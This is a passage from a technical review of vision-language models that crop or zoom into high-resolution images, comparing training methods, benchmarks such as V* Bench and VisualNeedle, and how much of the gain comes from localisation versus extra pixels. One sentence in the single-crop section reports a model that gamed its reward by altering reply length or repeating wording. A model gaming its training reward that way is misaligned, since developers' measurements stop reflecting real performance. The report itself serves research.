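Later work has tended to discourage long searches. *Deep But Reliable* (2025) uses a reward that penalizes redundant steps. *PixelEyes* (2026) builds its worked examples from Mini-o3's questions but drops over-turn masking, because it is designed to keep searches short.

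### One well-placed crop

Helm and Gurevych went furthest in this direction, with a model that can zoom only once. Their reward measures whether the crop affected what the model wrote next, so it needs no worked examples or labelled regions.

When the model answers correctly, the software assumes that its crop was a good one. It then creates a worse crop nearby and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same reply after seeing that crop instead. If P is the probability of the reply after the real crop and P′ its probability after the worse one, the reward is based on

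log(2P / (P + P′)).

If the crop made no difference, P and P′ are equal and the result is zero. If the reply is nine times as likely after the real crop, the result is 0.59. The maximum is 0.69. In practice, the software applies the formula to each token of the reply, limits extreme values and adds up the results. The model does not have to write a second reply, which reduces computation.

The worse crops get harder to tell from the real crop as training proceeds. At first they do not overlap it at all, but later they overlap it by up to 17.5% (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover). This progression is the curriculum in the paper's title. When Helm and Gurevych used only the easy comparisons, the model learned to earn the reward in other ways, such as changing the length of its reply or repeating its earlier wording.

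They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,698 questions from Pixel Reasoner's set, and then on the VisualProbe questions, rewarding only correct answers in this second stage. This produced the model that scored 89.0% on V* Bench. Before the VisualProbe stage, the model averaged 75.4% over V* Bench, MME-RealWorld and both versions of HR-Bench. Mini-o3 needed up to 16 crops to overtake the model at that stage. Long searches therefore add little on these benchmarks, although Lai and colleagues' results show they help on harder questions.

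The new reward may account for little of this. A version trained on the same questions with a simple DeepEyes-style bonus averaged 75.9% over the four benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for the best model. In an artificial test where the model had to find the one muffin in a grid of chihuahuas, the simple-bonus version scored higher (74.4% against 67.4%). Results also depended on the starting model. The method scored higher than the alternatives with InternVL3.5-8B after the second stage, but lower with Google's Gemma 4 E4B, where the team could not complete that stage.

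### Writing code and using a separate searcher

Cropping alone is not enough for some images, such as those with sideways or faint text. In *Thyme*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write short Python programs that can crop, enlarge, rotate, raise contrast, do calculations or combine several of these. The lead author, Yi-Fan Zhang, had also led the work on MME-RealWorld.

Thyme first learned from about 500,000 examples, which took around 200 hours of processor time. These examples included 100,000 questions that needed no code, so that the model also learned when to answer directly. Another 28,000 taught cropping, using the correct boxes from Wu and Xie's training data, and 14,000 showed how to straighten rotated images. The reinforcement learning stage added 10,000 high-resolution images that the team collected and annotated by hand.

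Reinforcement learning relies on varied attempts, which developers produce by sampling words with some randomness. This caused a problem for code, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. Zhang and colleagues kept the usual randomness for the reasoning text and removed it for the code. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous commands, stops programs after ten seconds and corrects small errors such as a box that extends beyond the image.

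*Thyme* reports consistent gains across nearly 20 benchmarks, but it is slow, as the comparison with VisLens showed. *S1-VL* (2026) uses the same approach for scientific images and keeps a program's variables available from one step to the next.

InSight-o3 divides the work between two models, as SEAL did. A reasoning model breaks down the question and describes a region to look for, such as "the chart showing the company's revenue in the last decade", and a searching model finds that region and returns it. Li and colleagues trained only the searcher, which is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the reasoner.

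The searcher trained on 10,186 regions of infographics with known boxes, and its reward rose with the overlap between its box and the correct one. It also trained on 15,303 questions that used collages, in which the relevant picture was hidden among others. For these, it earned the reward only if GPT-5-mini judged that the returned region had helped and GPT-5-mini's final answer was correct.

The trained searcher can be attached to other reasoning models without further training. The table shows accuracy on V* Bench.

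| Reasoning model | Alone | With the untrained searcher | With the trained searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 75.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 64.0% | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.8% | 80.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, images up to 1,280 × 1,280 pixels | 72.8% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, images up to 3,500 × 3,500 pixels | 80.1% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

Roughly half or more of the OpenAI models' gain came from adding an untrained searcher. Giving Gemini larger images raised its score by 7.3 points, almost as much as the trained searcher added with smaller images. On HR-Bench 4K, the searcher raised GPT-5-mini's score from 72.0% to 86.7%, but Gemini's score fell slightly with larger images, from 83.5% to 82.3%. On O3-Bench, Li and colleagues' set of questions about maps and charts, GPT-5-mini improved from 39.0% to 61.5%.

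### The same training with and without zooming

Most of the gains above are differences between a trained model and an untrained one, so they include the effect of whatever the model learned besides zooming. To isolate the effect of zooming, researchers have either trained a second model without the zoom tool or removed the tool from a model that had learned to use it.

| Model | How zooming was removed | V* Bench, without → with | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
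|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, original paper | Separate training in text only | 88.5% → 90.1% | 75.4% → 75.1% | 60.8% → 72.6% |
| DeepEyes, retrained by another team | Tool removed for the test | 83.3% → 85.5% | 73.5% → 71.5% | 68.9% → 69.9% |
| Pixel Reasoner, tested by Helm and Gurevych | Tool removed for the test | 78.0% → 84.8% | 68.0% → 73.6% | 57.4% → 67.0% |
| Helm and Gurevych's best model | Tool removed for the test | 85.3% → 89.0% | 76.3% → 79.1% | 68.5% → 73.0% |

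On V* Bench, text-only training produced a gain of 17.3 points, compared with 18.9 for DeepEyes, a difference of three questions. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the much larger difference on HR-Bench 8K and conclude that zooming is essential for fine detail. But their text-only model scored 4.5 points below the untrained model on that benchmark, so part of the difference may come from a training run that went badly.

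Other results also suggest that their individual runs vary. The text-only version and the version without a tool bonus both ended up not zooming, yet the first scored 75.4% on HR-Bench 4K and the second scored 53.4%. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) describes the retrained version in the table, which used DeepEyes's released code and official settings. The tool changed that version's score by only one or two points on each benchmark, and lowered it on HR-Bench 4K.

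Pixel Reasoner depends more on its tool, especially with larger images. Helm and Gurevych found that even with zooming, it averaged 72.3% over the four benchmarks, slightly below the 72.6% of a model they had trained without any tool. The untrained model averaged 57.6% and Mini-o3 averaged 76.1%, so they attribute about 80% of earlier improvements to training rather than zooming.

That percentage depends on their low score for the untrained model. Lai and colleagues' scores for the same model average 65.9%, which would lower the percentage to about 65%. With either baseline, most of the improvement on these benchmarks does not require cropping at test time.

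Training with a zoom tool may help a model even when the tool is absent. Helm and Gurevych's zooming models, tested without zooming, scored about one to two points higher on average than the models that had never had the tool. Helm and Gurevych suggest that practice locating objects improved the models' ordinary perception. The effect did not appear with InternVL or Gemma, where every model trained with the tool did worse without it than the model trained in text only.

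Developers have also begun to include this kind of training in general-purpose models. According to Helm and Gurevych, Alibaba had a larger model estimate how many tool calls each question needed, and rewarded Qwen3-VL for staying close to that number. This discourages both ignoring the tool and overusing it.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 86.4% on V* Bench and 78.9% on HR-Bench 4K in its default configuration. A general model had roughly caught up with Mini-o3 on both benchmarks, though these figures do not show how much zooming contributed. On the hardest VisualProbe questions, Qwen3-VL scored 31.6%, still more than 16 points behind Mini-o3, with its longer searches.

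## Harder benchmarks built after V* Bench was nearly solved (2025–2026)

The best general models of early 2026 had little room to improve on V* Bench. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, gave nine models a crop tool. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each answered 186 of the 191 questions correctly, compared with 189 for people. GPT-5.4 also scored 94.5% on HR-Bench, above the published human scores for both versions.

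Newer benchmarks require more than a close look at one or two objects. VisualProbe places small targets among many objects that a model could mistake for them. O3-Bench questions require evidence from several parts of a map or chart. ZoomBench pairs each full image with the region that contains the answer, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on the two. VisualNeedle uses crowded scenes and checks whether models rely on their crops.

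| | VisualProbe, hardest level | O3-Bench | ZoomBench | VisualNeedle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 106 | 345 | 845 | 300 |
| Images | Photographs, 20.9 megapixels on average | Charts and maps, about 4,600 × 4,000 pixels on average | Mostly over 800 × 800 pixels | Streets, shelves, documents and maps, 7.5 megapixels on average |
| Best score without zooming | 39.6% | 60.4% | 59.3% | 17.9% |
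| Best score with zooming | 48.0% | 69.7% | 78.3%, when given the correct region | 56.0% |
| Margin of error on the higher score | ±9.5 points | ±4.8 points | ±2.8 points | ±5.6 points |

The VisualProbe and O3-Bench scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### More distractors

Lai and colleagues made VisualProbe to train and test Mini-o3. It has three difficulty levels, and researchers mostly quote results for the hardest. When many objects resemble the target, a model finds many places to look in a coarse view and may have to check them one by one.

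Chen and colleagues compared how crowded the images in several benchmarks are, using one program to detect objects and another to outline separate regions.

| Benchmark | Objects per image | Outlined regions per image |
|---|---|---|
| HR-Bench 8K | 53 | 141 |
| V* Bench | 80 | 169 |
| VisualProbe, hardest level | 110 | 225 |
| VisualOverload | 129 | 187 |
| VisualNeedle | 123 | 352 |

These counts are rough because the programs may miss small objects. VisualOverload, a 2026 benchmark of very dense scenes, has the most detected objects. It also has 2,720 questions, so it can measure smaller differences between models than the other new tests can.

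Much of VisualProbe's difficulty seems to come from shrinking its images. When Li and colleagues limited images to 1,280 by 1,280 pixels, about a thirteenth of the average image's pixels, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.9% on the hardest level. With a limit of 3,500 by 3,500 pixels, it scored 39.6% without cropping. At that higher limit, adding the InSight-o3 searcher did not improve its score.

OpenAI's models were limited to the smaller size, which probably contributed to o3's low score of 23.6%. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 26.4% to 41.2% with the searcher. Mini-o3 scored highest at 48.0%, only about seven questions ahead of GPT-5-mini with the searcher.

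### Evidence in several places

O3-Bench has 163 questions about 117 chart images and 182 questions about 87 maps. A chart image contains several charts or tables, and a question may require reading a number from each and doing some arithmetic. The maps show, for example, campuses, parks and bus networks. To answer a question about a campus, a model might need the legend to learn what a symbol means, the index to find a building's number, and the map itself to judge which entrance is nearest. Li and colleagues left out maps of countries, states and cities because a model might answer questions about them from general knowledge.

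Software divided each image into blocks, such as a table, a chart or a legend. GPT-5 then wrote questions from descriptions and crops of these blocks, without the full image, which encouraged it to write questions that combine blocks. Annotators checked the results and rewrote many of the questions. The average image has 8.7 blocks, and the average question requires 2.4 of them.

Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%. The last option is "No Right Choice", which is correct for 7.2% of the questions, so a model sometimes has to rule out the other five.

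Models trained to zoom on photographs gained little or nothing here. Mini-o3 scored 29.1% and DeepEyes 27.0%, compared with 27.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model both started from. In the same comparison, Mini-o3 beat that model by 13 points on V* Bench, and DeepEyes beat it by 8.

Li and colleagues also gave two models the blocks needed for each question, as crops alongside the full image.

| Model, full image → with the correct blocks added | Charts | Maps | All questions |
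|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.4% → 74.2% | 43.2% → 61.5% | 39.0% → 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.9% → 39.3% | 24.4% → 31.9% | 27.4% → 35.4% |

The smaller model still missed almost two thirds of the questions when it had all the evidence, so its main difficulty must be reading the blocks or reasoning about them. This explains why learning to find things helped so little. GPT-5-mini depended much more on the crops, especially for charts, but it still missed 38.5% of the map questions.

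The crops also restored detail, because OpenAI's size limit reduces an average O3-Bench image to less than a tenth of its original pixels. GPT-5-mini's gain therefore comes from both the guidance on where to look and the sharper view.

### The same question in two views

In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) built ZoomBench by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions and answers about crops that each covered less than a tenth of an image. Three of the researchers then checked 1,960 candidates against both the crop and the full image, and kept 845. Of these, 621 are multiple choice and 224 need a written answer. Typical questions ask which flag a boat is flying or what colour the valve handle on a hydrant is.

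A model answers each question once from the full image and once from the crop alone. The difference is the "zooming gap",

gap = accuracy on the region − accuracy on the full image.

The table shows averages for eight models. The number of questions in each row follows from the published percentages.

| Skill | Questions | Full image | Region only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 204 | 36.8% | 55.9% | 19.1 points |
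| Reading text | 123 | 61.4% | 79.7% | 18.3 points |
| Colour | 242 | 50.6% | 72.2% | 21.5 points |
| Shape and structure | 155 | 53.4% | 78.4% | 25.0 points |
| Material | 61 | 53.9% | 77.3% | 23.4 points |
| Identifying objects | 60 | 55.8% | 76.5% | 20.6 points |

Counting stands out because models still got 44% of the questions wrong when shown only the relevant region, and better search cannot fix those errors.

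Wei and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to find and use evidence in the full image. But a crop also gives the target more tokens, so the gap includes questions where the model attended to the right place but could not make out the detail. It can also include questions that mean something different in the crop and the full image. In one example from the checking stage, the crop showed three tennis balls and the full image showed four. The researchers looked for such cases, but any they missed would widen the gap.

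A model with a smaller gap can still be less accurate. Wei and colleagues' own model, ZwZ-8B, had the smallest gap at 15.3 points, against 19.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini scored higher in both views, with 59.3% on full images and 78.3% on regions, compared with 58.1% and 73.4% for ZwZ-8B.

The region view shows what perfect localisation could achieve. Wei and colleagues did not report ZoomBench scores for models using a zoom tool, so it is unclear how much of the gap zooming would close in practice.

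### Questions designed against shortcuts

Chen and colleagues designed VisualNeedle to prevent models from scoring well without searching. Without images, eight of nine models scored between 39.5% and 52% on HR-Bench, well above chance. VisualNeedle requires written answers, and no model scored above 8.3% on it from the questions alone.

The targets are also small, filling at most a thousandth of the image in half of the questions. In an image of average size, that is the area of a square about 86 pixels wide. The questions cover text, colour, object identity, spatial relations and partly hidden objects.

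The third safeguard is a test called crop-black. The model chooses its crops as usual, but the software replaces each one with a black image of the same size. If the score stays high, the model did not need the crops.

| Model | Full image only | With crops | With black crops | Runs in which a crop contained the target | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 12.0% | 77.8% | 3.7 |
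| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 48.0% | 13.3% | 67.2% | 3.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 13.1% | 36.8% | 13.3% | 44.7% | 6.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 17.9% | 31.8% | 15.3% | 33.8% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 8.3% | 77.0% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 20.3% | 1.6 |

With black crops, every model's score fell to about its level without crops, or lower. The nine models still scored 76 to 87% on V* Bench with black crops. They had the full image throughout, so this mainly shows that they could answer most V* Bench questions without zooming.

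Cropping was also the only image tool the models needed. In a comparison that Chen and colleagues ran only once, three models scored 2 to 7 points lower when given additional tools, such as rotation and contrast adjustment.

### Why one crop is not enough

In one VisualNeedle question, the model must find a book with a given Chinese title in an image of a bookcase, then name the sixth book on the shelf below it. The answer is *One Hundred Years of Solitude*.

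The question asks for the target book's title, so a model can't search for that title and has to start with the other book, the landmark. Titles are hard to read in the full image, so the model may need to crop several shelves before it finds the landmark. It then needs a view of the shelf below wide enough to include the end of the row, so it can count to the sixth book. If the title is too small to read in that view, the model needs a close crop of the spine.

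A tight crop of the right book would make the title readable, but it would not show that the book was the sixth one or on the correct shelf. A method that searches only for objects named in the question would find the landmark and stop. The question also doesn't say which end to count from, so people and models have to assume it means the left.

Chen and colleagues traced several models on a similar question, about the blue object closest to a card with a panda on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's second crop covered about a quarter of the image and already contained the target. The model still had to check other objects to establish that this one was the closest, and it answered correctly after eight crops. GPT-5.2 first included the target in its fourteenth crop and still gave a wrong answer.

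### Finding, reading and reasoning

VisualNeedle shows most clearly where a search goes wrong, because it records both the target's position and every crop. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro captured the whole target in a crop about equally often, but GPT-5.4 answered only 31.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 must have captured the target and still answered wrongly in at least 46% of runs, compared with at least 22% for Gemini. These minimums assume that every correct answer came from a run in which the model had captured the target.

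This measure is generous because it counts the target as found if it lies anywhere inside a crop, even a crop of half the image. GPT-5.4 may have had the target in view without recognising it. In runs where it captured the target, it took 2.2 crops on average to do so and then made almost ten more, while Gemini made fewer than two more.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the crops that Gemini and GPT-5.4 requested with random parts of the image. Gemini's score fell from 56.0% to 25.7%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 31.2% to 23.7%. When the random crops excluded the target, Gemini scored 13.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 10.3%. Both models needed to see the target, but GPT-5.4 gained much less from choosing its own crops.

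Crops that showed the target more clearly helped most on text questions, where they raised the nine models' average accuracy by 26.6 points. They raised it by only 12.0 points on colour questions, so part of the difficulty with colour must lie in picking out the right object or judging its colour.

Of the other tests, O3-Bench can separate errors in finding the relevant region from later errors, but it cannot separate reading errors from reasoning errors, because either could cause a wrong answer after the correct crops. ZoomBench mostly separates finding from reading, since few of its questions besides counting need much reasoning. VisualProbe's published scores cover only final answers, so they do not separate any of these stages.

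VisualNeedle is hard for people too. Twelve annotators divided the questions so that three people attempted each one, and they could zoom freely and take up to five minutes per question. The majority answer was correct for 63.0% of questions, and at least one person was right on 74.7%. All three missed the remaining questions, about a quarter of the total, which suggests that some are ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too difficult to solve in five minutes. Gemini's 56.0% may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

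The seven-point gap between Gemini and people is also hard to interpret, because the human score comes from a vote among three people while Gemini's is an average of single attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers that did not exactly match the key, and human reviewers found its grading slightly too lenient. In one run, their corrections lowered Gemini's own score from 55.3% to 52.3%.

### Who made the tests

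Three of these benchmarks come from teams whose own methods have leading scores on them. Mini-o3 leads on VisualProbe partly because it was trained on questions from the same collection, though the test questions are separate.

Wei and colleagues trained ZwZ-8B to answer from the full image, using questions that larger models had written from crops. Gemini wrote ZoomBench's questions in much the same way, though the training and test images do not overlap. ZwZ-8B beat the model it started from by 20 points on ZoomBench, but by only 4 to 7 points on V* Bench, HR-Bench and the English part of MME-RealWorld.

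ZwZ-8B's starting model scored 45.8% on ZoomBench after training on DeepEyes's 47,000 questions, compared with 52.9% after training on 10,000 of ZwZ-8B's own training questions. On HR-Bench 4K, the DeepEyes questions produced the better result, 84.8% against 82.9%. Much of ZwZ-8B's lead on ZoomBench therefore probably comes from familiarity with the type of question.

The InSight-o3 searcher was trained on different kinds of images from those in O3-Bench. It also raised GPT-5-mini's scores on V* Bench and HR-Bench 4K, so the 22-point gain on O3-Bench is not an isolated result. But Li and colleagues had removed every O3-Bench question that GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a third model all answered correctly, which lowered the models' starting scores and left more room for the searcher to help.

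VisualNeedle, a paper mainly by Tencent researchers, does not propose a search method of its own. It reports that DeepEyes, run with its official code, scored 9.0% without zooming and 7.7% with zooming. ACTIVE-o3, another model of about 7 billion parameters trained to choose regions, rose only from 6.0% to 8.3% with zooming.

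## How much of the gain comes from more pixels and how much from finding the right place

A successful crop removes what surrounds the target, gives the target more tokens and often restores detail lost when the image was shrunk. On VisualNeedle, random crops cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by more than half, but the model still scored nine points higher with them than with no crops, partly because some happened to contain the target.

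### A comparison that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate these effects by testing one model on the same questions with either no crop, a random crop, a centre crop, a crop chosen by the method or an oracle crop. All the crops would be the same size, and the total number of tokens would stay the same. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, for example, the model would get 1,024 for the full image and 1,024 for the crop, or all 2,048 for the full image if there were no crop.

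| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Random crop and no crop | Whether a close-up helps wherever it lands |
| Centre crop and random crop | Whether the benchmark's targets tend to lie near the middle |
| Chosen crop and random crop | What the method's choice of location is worth |
| Oracle crop and chosen crop | What better localisation could still add |

To measure the effect of lost detail, researchers would also need a second oracle crop, cut from the shrunken image the model has already received and enlarged to the same size as the first. If the crop from the original image does better, the advantage must come from the extra detail.

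No study discussed here ran the whole comparison at an equal total budget, but several ran parts of it.

### A wider view at a fixed input size

Wang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with HR-Bench. They marked the objects each question was about and cut out views of several sizes centred on them, up to the full 8K image. They then tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL 1.5 on these views. As the view widened, accuracy fell in all four models and their measured uncertainty about the next word rose.

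The software shrank every view to the same fixed size, so the total size of the input cannot explain this. The target's share of the input did change. Shrinking a view 1,024 pixels wide to 336 pixels leaves a 40-pixel-wide object 13 pixels wide, while shrinking the full 8K frame to the same size leaves it less than two pixels wide.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to this loss of detail. But a wider view also contains more objects that could distract the model. The test does not separate these two explanations, so it shows only the combined value of a close view in the right place.

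### Six conditions on V* Bench

*Look Where It Counts* (Tiwari, Naik and colleagues, September 2026), a small preprint, comes closest to the full comparison. It tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the V* Bench images, limited to 1,280 pixels, with different crops added. The table shows the results for attribute questions.

| Crop added to the full image | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 81 |
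| Centre | 68.7% | 79 |
| Random | 71.4% | About 82 |
| Chosen for the most peaked answer | 85.2% | 98 |
| Chosen for the least peaked answer | 67.8% | 78 |
| Oracle | 100% | 115 |

The selection rule uses the model's own certainty. Software divides the image into a grid of 16 candidate crops and runs the model with each one. For every crop, it calculates the entropy of the model's answer distribution,

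H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y. Entropy is low when the probabilities are peaked, meaning that one answer takes most of the total. If one crop leads to probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% for the four options, the entropy is 0.43. If another leads to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 1.28, and the rule prefers the first crop. The rule needs neither the correct answer nor the target's location.

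Random and centre crops made almost no difference, so adding a close-up did not help on its own. The chosen crop produced 17 more correct answers than no crop, and the oracle crop another 17, so the rule achieved half the gain in correct answers that perfect localisation could provide. The oracle result applies only to attribute questions, since the same tight crops slightly lowered accuracy on spatial ones.

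The chosen crop covered the target for 80% of the attribute questions, compared with 18% expected by chance. If every crop that covered the target had helped as much as the oracle crop, and the rest had no effect, the chosen crops would have scored about 94% and the random ones about 76%, but both scored lower. Some of the grid's crops may have been too loose or cut through the target, and crops that missed the target may have caused new errors.

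The selection rule is also a flawed test of location. It runs the model 16 times and keeps the most certain answer, and models tend to be right more often when they are more certain. Some of the gain could come from choosing among 16 answers, whatever the crops contained. The same effect would lower the score when the least certain answer is kept. The team could have checked for this by applying the rule to 16 crops that all missed the target.

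The preprint also shows signs of being unfinished. The curves in one figure are captioned as an "illustrative reconstruction" that needs replotting from the underlying data before submission. The introduction claims a rise from about 70% to 85% for three models, but the comparison of crop types covers only one. The crop was added to the full image, so the model had more tokens with a crop than without one. The comparisons between random, centre and chosen crops are fairer in this respect.

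### The same crop size in different places

*InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) provides better evidence on location. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B each V* Bench image at up to 576 tokens, along with a crop from the original image that was one eighth of its width and height. They varied only the method of placing the crop.

| How the software placed the crop | Crops containing the target | Accuracy |
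|---|---|---|
| No crop | – | 61.3% |
| Model's attention, default layer | 7.3% | 62.3% |
| HiDe, another training-free method | 30.9% | 68.6% |
| Where the model's uncertainty is most sensitive to the image | 44.5% | 69.1% |
| Model's attention, best layer for the benchmark | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| Attention and sensitivity combined | 53.4% | 71.7% |

Accuracy rose with the share of crops that contained the target. When the crops almost always missed the target, the model gained only one point (two questions) from the additional image. In a separate test with crops placed by annotation, moving the crop elsewhere in the image left a gain of at most 1.6 points on V* Bench. This supports the preprint by Tiwari and colleagues, which found that random crops had a small effect on a different model.

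The link between including the target in the crop and answering correctly was weaker for crops half as wide and half as high as the image. At this size, the combined method's crops contained the target for 83.2% of questions, but accuracy was only 73.8%. A crop that large may include the target without making it much easier to see.

These results also allow a rough comparison at similar token totals, since the coarse full image and the larger crop together take at most 1,152 tokens. When Wu and colleagues gave the model the full image alone at up to 1,024 tokens, it scored 70.7% on V* Bench. Splitting the tokens between a coarse view and a crop scored about three points higher, a difference of six questions. On HR-Bench 4K, the same split scored 7.2 points higher (69.1% against 61.9%). With the default attention method, however, the split scored only 63.9% on V* Bench, worse than the full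 image alone.

### Enlarging what the model has already received

The tests so far used crops from the original image, so their gains could come from more tokens, recovered detail, or both. Ge and colleagues separated the two effects on questions that a model got wrong from the full image but right after an oracle crop. The table shows how many of these errors a smaller change could fix, across three models on V* Bench and ZoomBench. In every case, the model's first view had at most half the pixels of the original image.

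| What the model received | Errors fixed, correct region | Errors fixed, random region |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the region's existing tokens, added to the full image | 4–9% | 1–4% |
| The image with everything outside the region masked | 23–38% | 9–15% |
| The region cropped from the shrunken image, at the same size | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| The region cropped from the shrunken image and enlarged | 65–74% | 1–2% |

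Masking the surroundings, which removed distractions without enlarging the target, fixed at most 38% of the errors. Enlarging the same pixels fixed at least about two thirds. This suggests that distraction explains some of the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw with wider views, but that the target's size in tokens matters more.

The gain cannot be divided neatly between location and enlargement, because most of it appeared only when the model saw the right region enlarged. Enlarging the wrong region fixed almost no errors, and showing the right region at its original size fixed about a quarter of them.

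Models needed detail from the original image more often when the software had shrunk the first view more. When that view had a seventeenth of the original's pixels, 23 to 50% of the corrected errors required new detail, depending on the benchmark. With a quarter of the pixels, the share was 12 to 23%. Each halving of the pixel count multiplied the odds of needing new detail by about 1.5 to 1.6, after adjusting for the target's size.

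Wu and colleagues found a similar result by comparing average accuracy instead of individual errors. They cropped the same region from the original image and from a shrunken copy, then encoded both crops at the same resolution. Across 32 combinations of model, benchmark, token budget and crop, the crop from the shrunken copy produced a median of 85% of the gain from the original crop. Their budgets of 576 to 2,048 tokens shrink an average V* Bench image to between about an eighth and a half of its pixels. At these budgets, attributing the remaining 15% or so of the gain to new detail fits well with Ge and colleagues' figures.

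For objects, Ge and colleagues found that accuracy improved until the region was 6 to 12 times as wide as in the first view. Enlarging a crop beyond its original size helped even when it already had all the original pixels. For text, the benefit levelled off by about four times the initial width, and further enlargement lowered accuracy. When the team allowed any enlargement, 68 to 94% of the errors at the coarsest budget could be corrected without new detail.

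Ge and colleagues' figures leave out the questions that a crop made worse.

### What more tokens do without a crop

Raising a model's token budget for the full image is a simpler way to give it more detail. Wu and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing the prompt or the scoring.

| Largest number of tokens for the image | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | MME-RealWorld-Lite, perception |
|---|---|---|---|
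| 576 | 61.3% | 57.3% | 42.6% |
| 1,024 | 70.7% | 61.9% | 46.6% |
| 2,048 | 68.6% | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| 16,384 | 79.1% | 71.8% | 52.7% |

On V* Bench, the score was almost 18 points higher with the largest token budget than with the smallest, without any search. The dip at 2,048 tokens is a difference of four questions and may be due to chance. InternVL3-8B's score rose from 59.2% with one tile to 70.7% with up to twelve.

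The effect can be even larger for small text. In *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (Hu, Xu and Hu, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 47.9% with 98 tokens per image and 81.8% with 392, across five sets of questions about documents, charts and other images with text.

A crop adds less when the model's first view of the image has more pixels. Ge and colleagues found that models scored 91 to 95% on V* Bench with an oracle crop, however coarse the first view was. With only the coarsest view, they scored 48 to 59%, so perfect localisation added at least 32 points. At full resolution, the two Qwen models scored 79 to 84% without a crop and gained only 11 to 15 points from one. That gain involved no new pixels, because the models had already received the image at full size.

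Real methods do not always follow this pattern. Cropping with Wu and colleagues' combined method, at the best crop size, raised the V* Bench score by 15.1 points at 576 tokens and by 5.2 at 16,384. But HiDe, which adds a compact image that preserves the layout of the relevant parts, gained 7.8 points at the smaller budget and 12.5 at the larger one. One possible reason is that a sharper first view also makes the target easier to find.

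Hu and colleagues recorded where Qwen3-VL-4B directed its attention on documents while producing the correct answer from views of different quality, and drew a window around the peak. The window covered 54% of the evidence with a 98-token view, 70% with 392 tokens and 83% with 1,568, although it grew only from 6% to 9% of the image. The total share of attention on the evidence hardly changed. In the coarse view, the model attended to roughly the right area but not to the exact line of text.

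They used this finding to train a small add-on that chooses where to zoom. The add-on sees only a coarse view of the image, but it learns to predict where the model's attention would fall in a sharp view. This scored up to 6.5 points higher than training it on attention from the coarse view. The answering model had the same token limit for each view in both cases, so the gain came from the choice of where to zoom.

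Wu and colleagues argue that finding the region is "not the hard part", because even a crude signal from inside the model can select it. Their measurements support this mainly for large windows. When the window was half as wide and half as high as the image, the best method captured the target for 83.2% of questions at 576 tokens. When the window was one eighth as wide and high, it missed the target almost half the time.

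### How the baseline shapes the gain

A method looks more useful when the model it starts from scores low. In the preprint by Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.3% on all V* Bench questions without crops. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026), a causal audit of zooming models, reports 84.2% for the same model answering directly. Mao and colleagues report 82.7%.

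The choice of baseline changes the conclusion. With the chosen crops, the model in the preprint reached 83.2% overall, which is 11 points above its own baseline but one point below the audit's result with no crops.

The limit of 1,280 pixels probably explains some of the 12-point difference. If it applies to the longer side, it removes about two thirds of the pixels in an average V* Bench image. But the papers also used different prompts and scoring, so the difference can't be attributed to the limit alone, and baselines from different papers may not be comparable.

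Published scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show the same problem. In the studies from earlier sections, the model scored from 64.9% to 79.1% on V* Bench without zooming. In Wu and colleagues' tests, changing only the token budget moved its score from 61.3% to 79.1%, which covers that whole range.

A method's advantage over its competitors can also depend on the token budget. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) reports results at both 1,024 and 16,384 tokens for a model trained to crop. The model's lead over other methods was especially large at 1,024 tokens, and grew with image resolution.

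Scoring errors can have effects of a similar size. Wu and colleagues found that some earlier tests of InternVL3-8B had used a faulty prompt format, which left many answers blank. The scoring software also counted the English word "a" as option A. Correcting both problems raised the model's baseline from 47.6% to 59.2% on V* Bench and from 31.5% to 46.4% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. A new method that improved nothing would have appeared to gain about 12 to 15 points if it had been tested with both corrections and compared with the faulty baseline.

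### Better answers with no new pixels

If models fail to use some of the detail they have already encoded, it should be possible to improve their answers without cropping the image. Wu and colleagues' method, InCue, does this by changing how the model attends to its existing visual tokens.

InCue combines two signals for each token. One is the attention it receives from the words of the question. The other is its sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small change in the token would affect the entropy of the model's answer. The software multiplies the two,

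Jᵢ ∝ Aᵢ × Sᵢ,

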